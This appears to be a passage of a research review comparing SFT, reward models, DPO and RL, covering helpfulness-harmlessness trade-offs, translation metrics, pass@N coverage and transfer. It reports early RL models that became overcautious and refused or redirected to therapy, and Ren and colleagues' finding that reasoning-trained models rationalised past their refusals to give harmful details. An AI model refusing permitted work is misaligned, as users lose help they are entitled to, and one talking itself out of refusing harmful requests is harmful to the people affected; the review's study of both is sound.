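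A reward model trained on only one of these datasets did much worse than chance on the other, because refusing a request is usually both the least harmful answer and the least helpful. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) found the same problem in newer models. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, they trained 54 small reward models on HH-RLHF, some for helpfulness, some for harmlessness and some for both. On a test of requests that may sound dangerous, the models trained only for harmlessness were right 99% of the time when the assistant should refuse, but only 6% when it should answer.

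Training on both datasets together does not directly measure how people weigh the two aims. In the earlier example with helpfulness and risk, we could work out the weight w from a person's choice between a more helpful answer and a safer one, but Bai and colleagues did not explicitly ask anyone to make that trade-off. Crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer in one dataset and the more harmful answer in the other. How the reward model balances the two aims therefore depends partly on how much of each kind of data the developers include. The crowdworkers also recorded how strong each preference was, but Bai and colleagues only dropped the weakest preferences and gave the remaining comparisons equal weight.

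Some of Bai and colleagues' early RL models became far too cautious, recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers trace this to the way they collected the harmlessness data. Because the crowdworkers kept choosing the more harmful answer, the conversations got steadily worse, and the data contained few examples of a good reply to someone persistently asking for something harmful. A model could score well by refusing, but the researchers would have preferred it to explain why the request was harmful and perhaps try to change the person's mind.

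When both answers are bad, a comparison can be less informative than a demonstration. The labeler can only mark which answer is worse, while a person writing a demonstration can supply the good answer that neither model produced. Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during RL, and planned to have crowdworkers choose the best answer in future.

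Bai and colleagues' project can't show whether comparisons work better than demonstrations, because it included no model trained on human-written demonstrations. They started RL from a model they had trained to behave as if its prompt contained sample conversations with a good assistant. They also hired professional writers to produce the assistant's side of some conversations, and crowdworkers preferred the final model's answers about 57% of the time. A perfect copy of those writers would have won half the time, so the model may have done better than imitating them would allow. But Bai and colleagues warn that this result may not reflect performance on real tasks.

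It is also unclear how much accuracy a single reward model has to lose when it learns both aims. Tanwar and Atanasova took the test cases that at least one single-aim model got right and counted how many the combined model also got right. The average was 57% on helpfulness tests and 62% on harmlessness tests. These figures exaggerate the loss, because two models with opposite tendencies will between them get almost every case right, and no single model could match both. On an easy test of ordinary helpfulness, the combined models scored 88% and the helpfulness-only models 87%.

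Some of the loss is real, however. On one set of requests that a model should refuse, the harmlessness-only models were right 89% of the time, but the combined models kept only 33% of the cases that either kind of single-aim model got right. Shared neurons may be the cause. Tanwar and Atanasova found that nearly half of the neurons most active for one aim were also among the most active for the other. Copying the activity of these neurons from the single-aim models into the combined one pushed its judgements in opposite directions. Larger models may have less trouble, since Bai and colleagues' reward models improved on both aims as they grew and depended much less on the mix of data.

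### Why a reward model might be unnecessary

In all of these projects, comparisons came with additional data and training. A cleaner experiment would give two methods the same preference pairs and change only how they use them. One could train on the pairs directly, as DPO does, and the other could first use them to train a reward model. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) call these the offline and online approaches in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, and ask why the online approach should ever work better.

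All of the reward model's information about people's preferences in the dataset comes from the same pairs. Processing data cannot add information about where the data came from, a theorem known in information theory as the data processing inequality. Sampling new answers from the language model and scoring them with the reward model therefore adds no information about what people prefer.

Swamy and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealised case. Suppose people prefer A to B 80% of the time and B to C 80% of the time, and that their choices fit the Bradley-Terry model. A reward model would learn scores of 2.77 for A, 1.39 for B and 0 for C, up to an added constant. If RL then maximises the average reward plus the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probabilities, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. The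 three exponentials are in the ratio 16 : 4 : 1, so the policy chooses A 76% of the time, B 19% and C 5%.

The direct method skips the rewards and uses the model's own log-probabilities as scores. To predict that people prefer A to B, and B to C, 80% of the time, the model must make A four times as probable as B, and B four times as probable as C. The probabilities are again in the ratio 16 : 4 : 1, and the policy is identical.

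The theorem generalizes this. It assumes that training finds the exact optimum and that the reward model can represent the same set of scoring rules as the language model's log-probabilities. RL with the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model then has the same optimum as DPO, provided the language model can represent that optimum. These results hold for any number of preference pairs.

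A related theorem applies to SPIN, which compares demonstrations with the model's own answers. In the earlier example, only SPIN's first step matched SFT. But if the loss is linear in the difference between the two answers' scores, and the losing answers always come from the current model, the average update is the same as in SFT at every step. Generating the losing answers therefore takes computation without adding a signal, at least in this linear version.

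### The same pairs, used in two ways

The experimental results did not match the theory. Swamy and colleagues used open Pythia language models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters and the Reddit data from Stiennon and colleagues. They ran SFT on 117,000 summaries, then trained one copy of the model with DPO on about 93,000 preference pairs. For the online method, they trained a reward model on the same pairs, starting from the same SFT model. They then sampled 25 summaries for each post from the language model, paired the highest-scoring summary with the lowest-scoring one, and trained on these new pairs with DPO.

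Both methods therefore used the same starting model, human labels, training algorithm and number of updates, and differed only in the pairs used in the final training stage. GPT-4o judged the summaries, and the online method's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, whether training used all of the human comparisons or only a fraction of them. Online training even improved a model that had already been trained with offline DPO, without any new human labels.

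The theorem's assumptions must fail somewhere, and Swamy and colleagues examine five possible reasons before offering their own.

| Possible reason for the online advantage | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Feedback on the model's own answers is more useful | The reward model's scores contain no new information about human preferences |
| Offline DPO is worse at staying close to the starting model | Both methods used the same penalty, but the gap remained |
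| Extra samples make the optimisation easier | Nearly tripling the training set with new prompts barely helped |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Online training still improved the offline DPO model when all the pairs came from the SFT model |
| Reward models are better at judging unfamiliar answers | They were already better on familiar ones, which needs its own explanation |

The evidence against the first reason is weaker than the rest. The data processing inequality limits only what a perfect learner could extract, so pairs sampled from the model might still help in a real training run by focusing the updates on mistakes the model actually makes. One of the experiments suggests this. Online training from the SFT model was only about as good as offline DPO when the SFT model had written all the original pairs and GPT-4o had labelled them, which meant that the offline method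 also learned from the model's own answers. Swamy and colleagues expected this result because the reward model was only relabelling similar samples. They accept that several of the rejected explanations may account for part of the gap.

### Judging and generating

Their own explanation is that judging a summary can be simpler than writing one. In a maze, for example, a judge only has to check that a route reaches the exit without passing through a wall, whereas a policy needs to know which way to turn at every junction. If a network can learn a simple rule from fewer examples than a complicated one, it may learn to judge summaries well from a set of comparisons too small to teach it directly to write them well. RL can then use computation to find a policy that scores highly under the simple rule.

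This can happen even if both networks have the same size and architecture. An ordinary reward model scores the finished summary. A language model that serves as its own reward model has to build up that score token by token, and each token's probability depends on how good the possible continuations are. It therefore has to learn something about planning as well as quality. Swamy and colleagues found that ordinary reward models were more accurate on held-out comparisons than language models trained on the same pairs to score token by token. Adding DPO's reference model reduced accuracy further.

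They also varied the size of the reward model and used it to pick the best of several summaries. A reward model much smaller than the language model did almost as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one hardly helped. This makes sense if judging Reddit summaries is fairly simple.

A stronger test is to make generating as easy as judging, which should remove the online advantage. Swamy and colleagues did this by asking for two-word summaries. A model that can judge such short summaries needs hardly any more skill to write the best one. The advantage shrank to about one percentage point. However, GPT-4o supplied the labels and the reference summaries, and two-word summaries may leave less room for improvement.

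Another experiment was meant to make judging harder by replacing human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score that measures how closely a summary matches the wording of a reference. A judge that knew the reference could write the ideal summary by copying it, so judging would again be no simpler than generating. Online training brought no improvement, although another pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so the model had not reached its limit. But the learned reward model could not see the reference and was probably a poor judge of how closely a summary matched it. Any method that relies on an accurate reward model would have failed for that reason.

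The proposed explanation fits most of the results, and its predictions about the two special cases were correct. It also implies that the advantage should disappear with unlimited preference data and be larger in tasks that require long-term planning. Swamy and colleagues did not test the prediction about long-term planning, and results on summaries of at most 53 tokens provide little evidence about agents that work for hours.

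These experiments compare two ways of using preference pairs after SFT, and show that how the human labels are used in training can matter even when the labels stay the same. They don't compare SFT with RL, and can't show how many more demonstrations would have closed the gap. Even the online method trained with DPO on a single batch of samples, whereas RL usually keeps scoring new answers during training.

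The theoretical objection also applies only to a reward model that learns from a fixed dataset. A true verifier adds information, because running a test suite on a model's new program may give a result that nobody could have worked out from the training examples. People who judge new answers also add information. Bai and colleagues also called their procedure "online", but they collected fresh human comparisons of answers from their latest models about once a week. To check that the benefit did not come just from having more data, they trained one model on 44,000 comparisons from the first round and another on the same number drawn equally from early, intermediate and recent models, with all other settings the same. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture.

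## Experiments on the gap between the loss and the score

Machine translation researchers could train models on a computed score, BLEU, long before anyone used reward models to train chatbots. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many of a translation's words and short phrases also occur in a reference translation, with a penalty for translations that are too short. Cross-entropy and BLEU use the same reference translations, so training on BLEU requires no new human data. Translation therefore tests the third complaint more cleanly than the preference experiments do.

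### Training translators on BLEU

In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) trained small models to translate German talks, write headlines for news articles and caption photographs. They first tried REINFORCE on an untrained model. With about 10,000 words to choose from at every step, the model almost never wrote anything worth rewarding, so it did not improve.

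Their method, MIXER, therefore starts with cross-entropy training. The model then writes only the last two or three words of each text itself and learns them from the score, while cross-entropy still trains the earlier words. The model gradually writes more of each text until it writes all of it. The researchers also tested an older method, DAD, which keeps the cross-entropy loss but mixes the model's own words into the text it continues from.

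| Task and score | Cross-entropy | DAD | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, BLEU | 17.7 | 20.1 | 20.7 |
| Headlines, ROUGE-2 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 16.2 |
| Captions, BLEU | 27.8 | 28.2 | 29.2 |

In translation, DAD achieved about four-fifths of MIXER's gain without training on BLEU, so most of that gain may come from practice at continuing the model's own text. DAD did not help with headlines, where training on the score itself seems to have mattered more. The score for headlines was ROUGE-2, which measures how many of the reference's two-word sequences appear in the output. Training on ROUGE-2 lowered the headlines' BLEU to 5.8, from 8.2 for the cross-entropy model, while training on BLEU raised it to 9.3.

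*Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2015) sampled up to 100 translations of each sentence, added the reference, and rescaled the model's probabilities for this set so that they summed to 1. Training then raised the set's average BLEU, weighted by these probabilities. In the paper's example, three candidate translations score 1.0, 0.5 and 0.3. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 averages 0.50, and one that gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 averages 0.83. Unlike SFT, this method accounts for the difference between the second-best candidate and the worst.

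On Chinese-to-English translation, BLEU rose by up to 7.2 points, from 33.7 to 40.9. The gains on English-to-French and English-to-German were only about 1.5 points. Two people compared translations of 100 Chinese sentences without knowing which system had produced them. They preferred the translations from minimum risk training about 54% of the time and those from cross-entropy 23% of the time, and otherwise saw no difference.

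Google had less success with human raters. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a much stronger model, trained on 36 million English–French sentence pairs and then with RL, using a reward similar to BLEU. After RL, BLEU rose from 38.95 to 39.92 for English to French but fell from 24.67 to 24.60 for English to German. Raters then scored French translations produced by combinations of eight models on a scale from 0 to 6. RL had raised the combined system's BLEU from 40.35 to 41.16, but its average rating went from 4.46 to 4.44. Human translations averaged 4.82.

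Google suggested three possible reasons: the raters saw only 500 sentences, the gain in BLEU was small, and BLEU may not match what people value. Google left RL out of its experiments on the much larger datasets used for Google Translate.

A better search procedure could also replace part of the gain from RL. Translation programs usually keep several partial translations and choose the most probable one at the end, which favours short translations. Google corrected for length and for untranslated source words, which raised the cross-entropy model's BLEU on development data from 30.3 to 31.4. The RL model improved only from 32.0 to 32.2, so its lead shrank from 1.7 points to 0.8.

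### A reward that never changes

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, questioned whether the reward caused such gains. RL with a BLEU reward raised their German-to-English model from 30.31 to 30.73 BLEU. When they repeated the training with a constant reward of 1, the score still rose to 30.72.

The updates from a constant reward average out to zero, so the model should learn nothing from them. But each update depends on the words the model happened to sample, and these are mostly words to which it already gives a high probability. Most updates therefore make likely words even more likely. Choshen and colleagues found that the model's predictions had become more concentrated after RL, which may improve translations slightly for the same reason that a low temperature helped the chess models.

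They also simulated RL on single words, starting from a real translation model's predictions. Even after 100,000 updates, the best word became the model's first choice only if it had started second. In the real model, when the reference word was not the first choice, it ranked fourth or lower about half the time. The problem is again exploration, since RL can't reward a word that the model hardly ever samples.

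Choshen and colleagues showed that minimum risk training doesn't necessarily maximise the expected score, because it rescales the probabilities of the sampled translations. The shortfall can be small, though. In their counterexample, the method converges to an average reward of 0.5605 when 0.5625 is possible.

In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) replied that Choshen and colleagues had tested RL where there was little left to learn. When they continued training on the same kind of text, they too gained only about half a point. They then took a model trained on other material and adapted it to subtitles of talks.

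| Further training on the subtitles | BLEU |
|---|---|
| none | 20.35 |
| RL, constant reward | 20.35 |
| RL, BLEU as the reward | 22.62 |
| RL, BLEU minus the average reward | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training | 27.08 |
| SFT on the reference translations | 29.38 |

The reward clearly mattered. Subtracting the average reward helped because it let training push the model away from its worse translations. But SFT beat every method that trained on the score, as expected when reference translations provide a target for every word. Kiegeland and Kreutzer conclude that RL is most promising where nobody has written reference translations but someone can score the model's attempts.

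### Legal translation in 2026

More recent experiments start from large language models, which can translate well before any special training. *Reasoning Before Translation* (An, Jungo and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT and RL on Swiss legal texts in German, French, Italian and English, using about 18,000 sentence pairs for training. It tested two kinds of SFT, one on translations alone and one that also included written reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. For RL, the models wrote their own reasoning, and the reward was mainly ChrF, a score similar to BLEU that compares short sequences of characters. The table gives ChrF on new sentences.

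| Model | Before training | SFT | SFT with reasoning | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 50.5 | 50.0 | 42.8 | 54.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 51.8 | 51.4 | 49.4 | 56.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 56.7 | 55.9 | 53.3 | 57.3 |

RL did best even though it made only one pass through the data, while SFT made up to ten. It also did best on three scores that were not part of the reward. SFT on translations looked a little better when measured by one of these, METEOR, on which it slightly improved all three models.

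The data may partly explain the poor results of SFT with reasoning. An and colleagues took the reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 but replaced the model's translation with the official one, so the examples could end with a translation that the reasoning didn't lead to. They also cut off examples longer than 1,024 tokens.

A legal expert rated 240 translations from 1 to 10. These ratings correlated at only 0.05 with ChrF and 0.24 with COMET, a score from a neural network trained to judge translations. RL raised the smallest model's COMET from 77.1 to 79.5, which is somewhat better evidence of improvement than its ChrF. But An and colleagues used the expert's ratings to check the scores, not to compare the training methods. As with Google's system in 2016, it is uncertain how much of the gain a reader would notice.

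Google has returned to RL for translation. It trained its 2026 TranslateGemma models with SFT and then with RL that used several learned measures of translation quality as the reward.

### When the loss gets worse and the answers improve

The loss can also diverge from quality during SFT itself. Developers usually set aside some demonstrations and calculate the loss on them, which is called the validation loss. If the validation loss starts to rise while the training loss keeps falling, the model is overfitting, and the standard advice is to stop training.

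*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that InstructGPT's SFT models began to overfit on validation loss after one epoch (one pass through the data). OpenAI still trained them for 16 epochs, because more training improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings.

A model's loss can rise even as its answers improve. Suppose an answer can begin with either of two equally good words, and people use each half of the time. A model that gives each a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.693 on that word. If more training moves the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the average loss rises to 1.204, although the answers are just as good. This increase could outweigh any reduction in loss from improvements elsewhere in the answers.

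Newer reasoning models behave similarly. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that accuracy on competition mathematics and programming kept rising until the fifth or sixth epoch. Its developers suggest that some overfitting may help with long answers, where a model has to continue from its own text.

A rising validation loss can still be a useful warning. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that with repeated epochs, scores after SFT kept improving while the validation loss eventually rose sharply, and that these overtrained models gained less from later RL. The models with the best scores after SFT were usually not the best after RL. *EvoLM* (2025) tested between 1 and 32 epochs on 100,000 examples. Scores on familiar kinds of problems levelled off at around 8 epochs, and RL improved the longest-trained models less.

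### More accurate, but with fewer chances

A loss of variety could explain this, since RL needs a model whose answers sometimes differ. Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, measured such a loss using pass@N, the chance that at least one of N sampled answers is correct. Pass@N matters when a verifier can pick out the correct answer. They trained Llama-3-8B, a pretrained model from Meta, on 12,000 MATH problems to answer without reasoning, and tested it on 500 others.

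| Epochs of SFT | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

Each additional epoch raised the chance that a single answer was right, but lowered the chance that a set of 256 or about 4,000 answers included a right one. The same pattern appeared in the 70-billion-parameter version of the model. Many MATH answers are short numbers, so some of the successes in 4,000 attempts may be lucky guesses. That makes the highest figures weaker evidence of mathematical ability, but it doesn't explain why they fell with further training.

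This conflict can occur only with two or more problems, because on a single problem pass@N rises with p, the probability of the correct answer, for every N. Chen and colleagues compare a model that gives the correct answers to two problems probabilities of 1 and 0 with a model that gives them 0.1 each. The first model has a pass@1 of 50% and the second 10%. But the first always fails on the second problem, so its pass@N stays at 50%, while the second model reaches 52% with 7 attempts and 99% with 44.

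The example shows that accuracy and coverage can conflict, but not that minimising cross-entropy favours the first model. As with models A and B earlier, the second has the lower loss, because the first gives a correct answer a probability of 0 and so has an infinite loss. Chen and colleagues treat minimising cross-entropy as equivalent to maximising pass@1 on the training set, but the two are guaranteed to agree only when the model can fit every answer perfectly.

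A large network can fit its training problems almost perfectly by memorising them, but it may then be just as confident about new problems. Chen and colleagues found that the probability the model gave its top answer on the test problems rose with each epoch, and that only a small portion of its most confident answers were correct.

Cross-entropy on the test problems would show this damage. If 4,000 attempts would more likely than not all miss a correct answer, that answer has a probability below 0.00017 and a loss above 8.6. The decline in coverage therefore comes from overfitting to a fixed set of problems. Stopping after one epoch would have avoided it, but would also have given up the improvement in pass@1.

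Easy problems contributed most to the decline. Early in the first epoch, training on problems of any difficulty improved pass@256 on the test set. By the end of that epoch, training on the second-easiest level no longer improved it, and training on the easiest level lowered it.

How confident a model should be depends on the number of attempts. Suppose it has narrowed a problem down to two answers, one with a 60% chance of being right and the other with a 40% chance. With one attempt, it should always give the first. With two, it does best by giving the first 60% of the time, which gives it a 76% chance of success, compared with 60% if it always gives the first. With ten, the best proportion is 51%. Chen and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the best confidence in general, and both fall as the number of attempts grows.

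### Losses for more than one attempt

Their remedy, direct coverage optimisation (DCO), puts the chance of success in N attempts into the loss:

L_DCO = −log(1 − (1 − p)ᴺ)

Its gradient is the ordinary SFT gradient multiplied by

F = Np(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹ / (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ)

For N = 1, F is 1 and the loss is plain cross-entropy. For N = 256, an answer with a probability of 0.1% keeps 88% of its gradient, one with 1% keeps 21%, and one with 5% keeps practically none. Training therefore barely raises an answer's probability once 256 attempts would almost certainly include it. DFT, the SFT variant discussed earlier, instead gives the most weight to likely tokens.

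This loss is differentiable and, for direct answers, uses the same demonstrations as SFT, without sampling or reward. In this case, a better surrogate objective made RL unnecessary. On MATH, models trained for a given number of attempts did best when tested with about that many, so no single setting was best for every number of attempts.

Chen and colleagues also tested DCO on formal proofs, which are much harder to guess. With 4,000 attempts per theorem, a model trained with ordinary SFT proved 37.4% of the problems in the MiniF2F benchmark, and DCO on whole proofs raised this to 38.7%. Limiting the model's confidence at each proof step gave 39.5% at the best of four settings, though two settings brought no improvement. Pooling the attempts of five models, four with different settings and one with ordinary SFT, gave 43.6%, compared with 39.5% for the ordinary model with the same total number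 of attempts.

The problem was much milder when the models wrote out their reasoning. With ordinary SFT, pass@64 on MATH rose from 51.2% after the first epoch to a peak of 61.7%, then slipped to 60.9% by the fifth. DCO reached 64.3%, but its pass@1 was 7.8%, compared with 9.9% for ordinary SFT. It was also harder to apply, because Chen and colleagues had to sample from the model to estimate each answer's total probability across all lines of reasoning.

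Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, extend the idea to other ways of using a model. They replace p with p̃, the probability that the whole procedure gives the right answer, and minimise −log p̃. The SFT gradient is then multiplied by

(p / p̃) × (dp̃ / dp)

For pass@N, this is the same factor as in DCO. For a majority vote, they approximate success as the correct answer getting at least k of the N votes. With two votes needed out of three, p̃ = 3p² − 2p³ and the factor is 6(1 − p)/(3 − 2p). It is close to 2 when the correct answer is very unlikely, 1.5 at p = 0.5 and 0.5 at p = 0.9, so training puts less weight on raising p when the correct answer is already likely to win. The approximation ignores how the wrong answers split the remaining votes. In a real vote, 35% may be enough if the most common wrong answer has 10%.

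Ousherovitch and Tewari fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on MATH. Optimizing for 64 attempts raised pass@64 from 59.8% to 67.6% but lowered pass@1 from 15.8% to 13.5%. Majority voting improved less. With 16 votes, accuracy rose from 23.6% to 25.9%, and each figure has a standard error of about 2 points. Standard RL also left their models with too little variety to benefit much from extra attempts, so overconfidence is not limited to cross-entropy, and they apply their method to RL as well.

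Changing the training data can have a similar effect without changing the loss. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026) asked a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for five solutions to each programming problem, each time showing it the earlier ones and requesting something different. They then ran ordinary SFT on all five solutions, including incorrect ones, with the earlier attempts removed from the prompt.

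| Programming benchmark | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@100 before | pass@100 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 75.7% | 73.5% | 85.1% | 96.0% |
| MBPP+ | 66.5% | 64.8% | 74.9% | 87.4% |
| DS-1000 | 35.7% | 29.3% | 50.7% | 63.2% |

A control model trained on five independently sampled solutions per problem gained less than two points on the first two benchmarks and lost 3.4 on the third. The improvement therefore came from the variety of the examples. It also held on new problems when Fithian and colleagues trained on one half of each benchmark and tested on the other.

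Raising the temperature can recover some of this coverage without any training. At the best of 12 temperatures, the original model's pass@100 on HumanEval+ was 91.0%, more than halfway from 85.1% to 96.0%. Its correct programs were still less varied in structure than the fine-tuned model's, and at slightly higher temperatures it no longer wrote valid code reliably.

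## Experiments on reasoning tasks: transfer and discovery

In most of the experiments so far, the test problems resembled the training problems. Another criticism of SFT is that fine-tuned models perform poorly when the task changes, while models trained with RL adapt. This is a claim about transfer, which is how much training on one task helps with another. Discovery is harder than transfer because the model has to find a method that was not in its training data.

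### A card game with new rules

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) gave this criticism its slogan. The experiments used two tasks with changeable rules. In one, a card game, the model gets four playing cards and has to combine their values into 24, using each card once. During training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the test they count as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt includes the new rule. With a jack, 2, 4 and 8, the model can answer 10 + 2 + 4 + 8 under the training rule, but under the new rule it needs an answer such as (11 − 8) × 2 × 4.

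In the other task, the model follows written directions through city streets. During training it names each turn as a compass direction, such as "northeast", and in the test it has to use relative directions, such as "left" or "slightly right". Both tasks also had versions with images, in which the researchers changed what the model saw. They trained it on cards in black suits and tested it on red ones, or trained it on routes in New York and tested it in other cities.

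Chu and colleagues first ran SFT on Meta's Llama-3.2-Vision-11B. They then trained one copy of the resulting model with more SFT and another with RL, using equal amounts of computation. During RL, a program checked each answer and returned the verdict to the model, which could then try again.

| Changed test | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
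| Cards as images, new values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation by text, left and right | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation by images, left and right | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards as images, red suits | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation by images, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The figures for navigation with left and right are the share of single steps that were correct. The percentages for new cities match 3, 2 and 14 successes out of 18, so that test was probably small.

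Every score fell with more SFT and rose with RL. One reason for the SFT result may be that the rule in the prompt never changed during training, so a model could reach the same loss without using it. But the RL runs also used only one rule, so this can't be the whole explanation. RL may have changed the model less, because it reinforces answers that the model already gives.

The card results are less impressive than the slogan, since even the RL model failed 85% of the time under the new values. Its improvement also depended on repeated attempts. In a separate comparison with a fixed computing budget, RL with one check per problem gained 0.5 percentage points under the new rule, while RL with ten checks gained 6.0.

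RL also needed some SFT to work. When Chu and colleagues applied RL directly to the base model in the card game, every run failed because the model produced rambling output that the checker could not reward. When they started from a checkpoint with too much SFT, RL could not restore performance under the new rule. The experiment is therefore better evidence for moderate SFT followed by RL than for replacing SFT with RL.

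### Longer training and better examples

The demonstrations in that experiment did not include long written-out reasoning. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo et al., 2026) cites several studies in which models trained without such reasoning generalised poorly.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, tested how much transfer depends on training length and the kind of example. They took about 20,000 mathematics problems, had Qwen3-32B write long solutions, and kept only those with correct answers. After one epoch on these solutions, Qwen3-14B-Base was much better at mathematics, only slightly better at some other subjects, and worse at following instructions. Earlier studies had stopped at about this point and concluded that SFT did not transfer.

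Ren and colleagues continued training to eight epochs. On several tests outside mathematics, scores first fell, then recovered and rose above those of the original model. While scores were down, the model wrote very long answers and kept pursuing approaches that led nowhere. Later its answers grew shorter and more accurate. The model seems to have learned to imitate the form of long reasoning before it could use such reasoning effectively.

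Repetition was part of the reason. With the same batch size and number of updates, a model trained for eight passes over 2,500 problems scored 59.9% on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, compared with 46.8% after one pass over 20,000. These scores are for single answers. The experiments with pass@N showed that repeated epochs can still reduce the number of problems a model solves in many attempts. Sixteen epochs at a high, constant learning rate also lowered scores broadly, including in mathematics.

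The choice of examples mattered at least as much. Each dataset in the table has about 20,000 examples, and training always used the ordinary SFT loss.

| Training data for Qwen3-14B-Base | Competition mathematics | Programming | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| The same solutions, reasoning removed | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
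| Human solutions of mixed quality | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Countdown with long reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

The human solutions answered the same mathematics problems but often left out steps, and training on them cut the programming score almost in half. Someone who had tried only that dataset could easily have blamed the loss function for the drop.

Countdown is an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Its examples contain hardly any mathematical knowledge, but they show the model trying an approach and backtracking when it fails. Training on them improved performance in programming and science, so this behavior seems to carry over to other subjects.

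Training on Countdown did not improve mathematics for every model. InternLM2.5-20B, a weaker base model despite its size, gained less than one point on 500 MATH problems. Qwen3-1.7B improved little or got worse on every test, even when trained on the mathematics examples. A stronger model may already know the content and only need to learn a way of working through it.

The same training, SFT on mathematics with long reasoning, also made all three models that Ren and colleagues tested comply with harmful requests far more often. Training on the same problems and solutions without the reasoning had a much smaller effect. The original models often refused at once, whereas the trained ones began with a warning, justified continuing "for educational purposes", and then gave the harmful details. A rule-based search found such rationalisations in 67% of answers after training with long reasoning,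 31% after training without it and 6% before training. Ren and colleagues suggest that this is also a kind of transfer, in which the model has learned to work around obstacles and treats its own refusal as an obstacle.

They also compared SFT with GRPO, using the same base model, problems and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, but its training examples came from a larger model, which gave it information that RL did not receive. The total computation also differed. The result shows that RL does not always transfer better, but it does not show that SFT is the better method.

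### As many answers as RL receives

RL usually trains on many answers to each problem, while SFT often trains on one. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed this difference in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for one pass over about 17,000 mathematics problems, sampling eight answers per problem. They then ran SFT on the original model, using answers from the RL-trained model and from the larger Qwen3-14B.

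The table gives average scores on 12 tests outside mathematics. The original model scored 33.8 and the RL-trained one 43.8.

| Source of the SFT answers | One correct answer per problem | About 138,000 answers, as in RL |
|---|---|---|
| RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% RL-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |

SFT on the RL model's answers matched RL when it used as many answers as RL had. The 90/10 mixture scored 0.6 higher than RL, but each average has a standard error of about 0.4, and Hou and colleagues did not repeat the training with different random seeds. The evidence that SFT matched RL is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it outperformed RL. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5.

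The extra answers helped because they were different, not just because training took longer. Three passes over the 39,623 correct answers used nearly as much computation as one pass over the full set, but led to lower scores. Hou and colleagues had another model label the solution methods in the answers, and found that larger datasets covered more of the rare ones. When they removed answers that used rare methods from the training data, the number of the trained model's correct answers that used such methods on one test fell from 108 to 40.

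About 71% of the responses in the full dataset had wrong final answers. SFT made these responses more likely, whereas RL makes responses with wrong answers less likely, yet the two methods performed equally well. The wrong responses may contain useful intermediate steps, but the result also suggests that much of the improvement on these tests has little to do with learning which answers are right.

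The individual scores also suggest that part of what looks like better reasoning may be finishing more often with a readable answer. Three of the 12 tests account for about four-fifths of RL's average gain. One of them, MMLU-Pro, has questions with up to ten options, so guessing would score roughly 10%. The original model scored 9.2%, the RL model scored 45.7%, and the model trained on one Qwen3-14B answer per problem scored 1.1%. This last score is so far below guessing that the grader probably could not find an answer in the expected form.

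RL may also benefit from ignoring some problems. If all eight answers to a problem are right, or all are wrong, their rewards are equal, so GRPO learns nothing from them. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes part of RL's advantage in models that process images to this implicit focus on problems of medium difficulty, and reports that filtering the SFT data narrows the gap. Consistent with this, Hou and colleagues also found that leaving out the problems RL never solved improved SFT's scores outside mathematics.

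These experiments weaken the claim that the SFT loss prevents transfer. They provide little evidence about discovery, because most of the answers in the successful datasets came from a model already trained with RL, so SFT could pass on what RL had found.

### Reasoning without demonstrations

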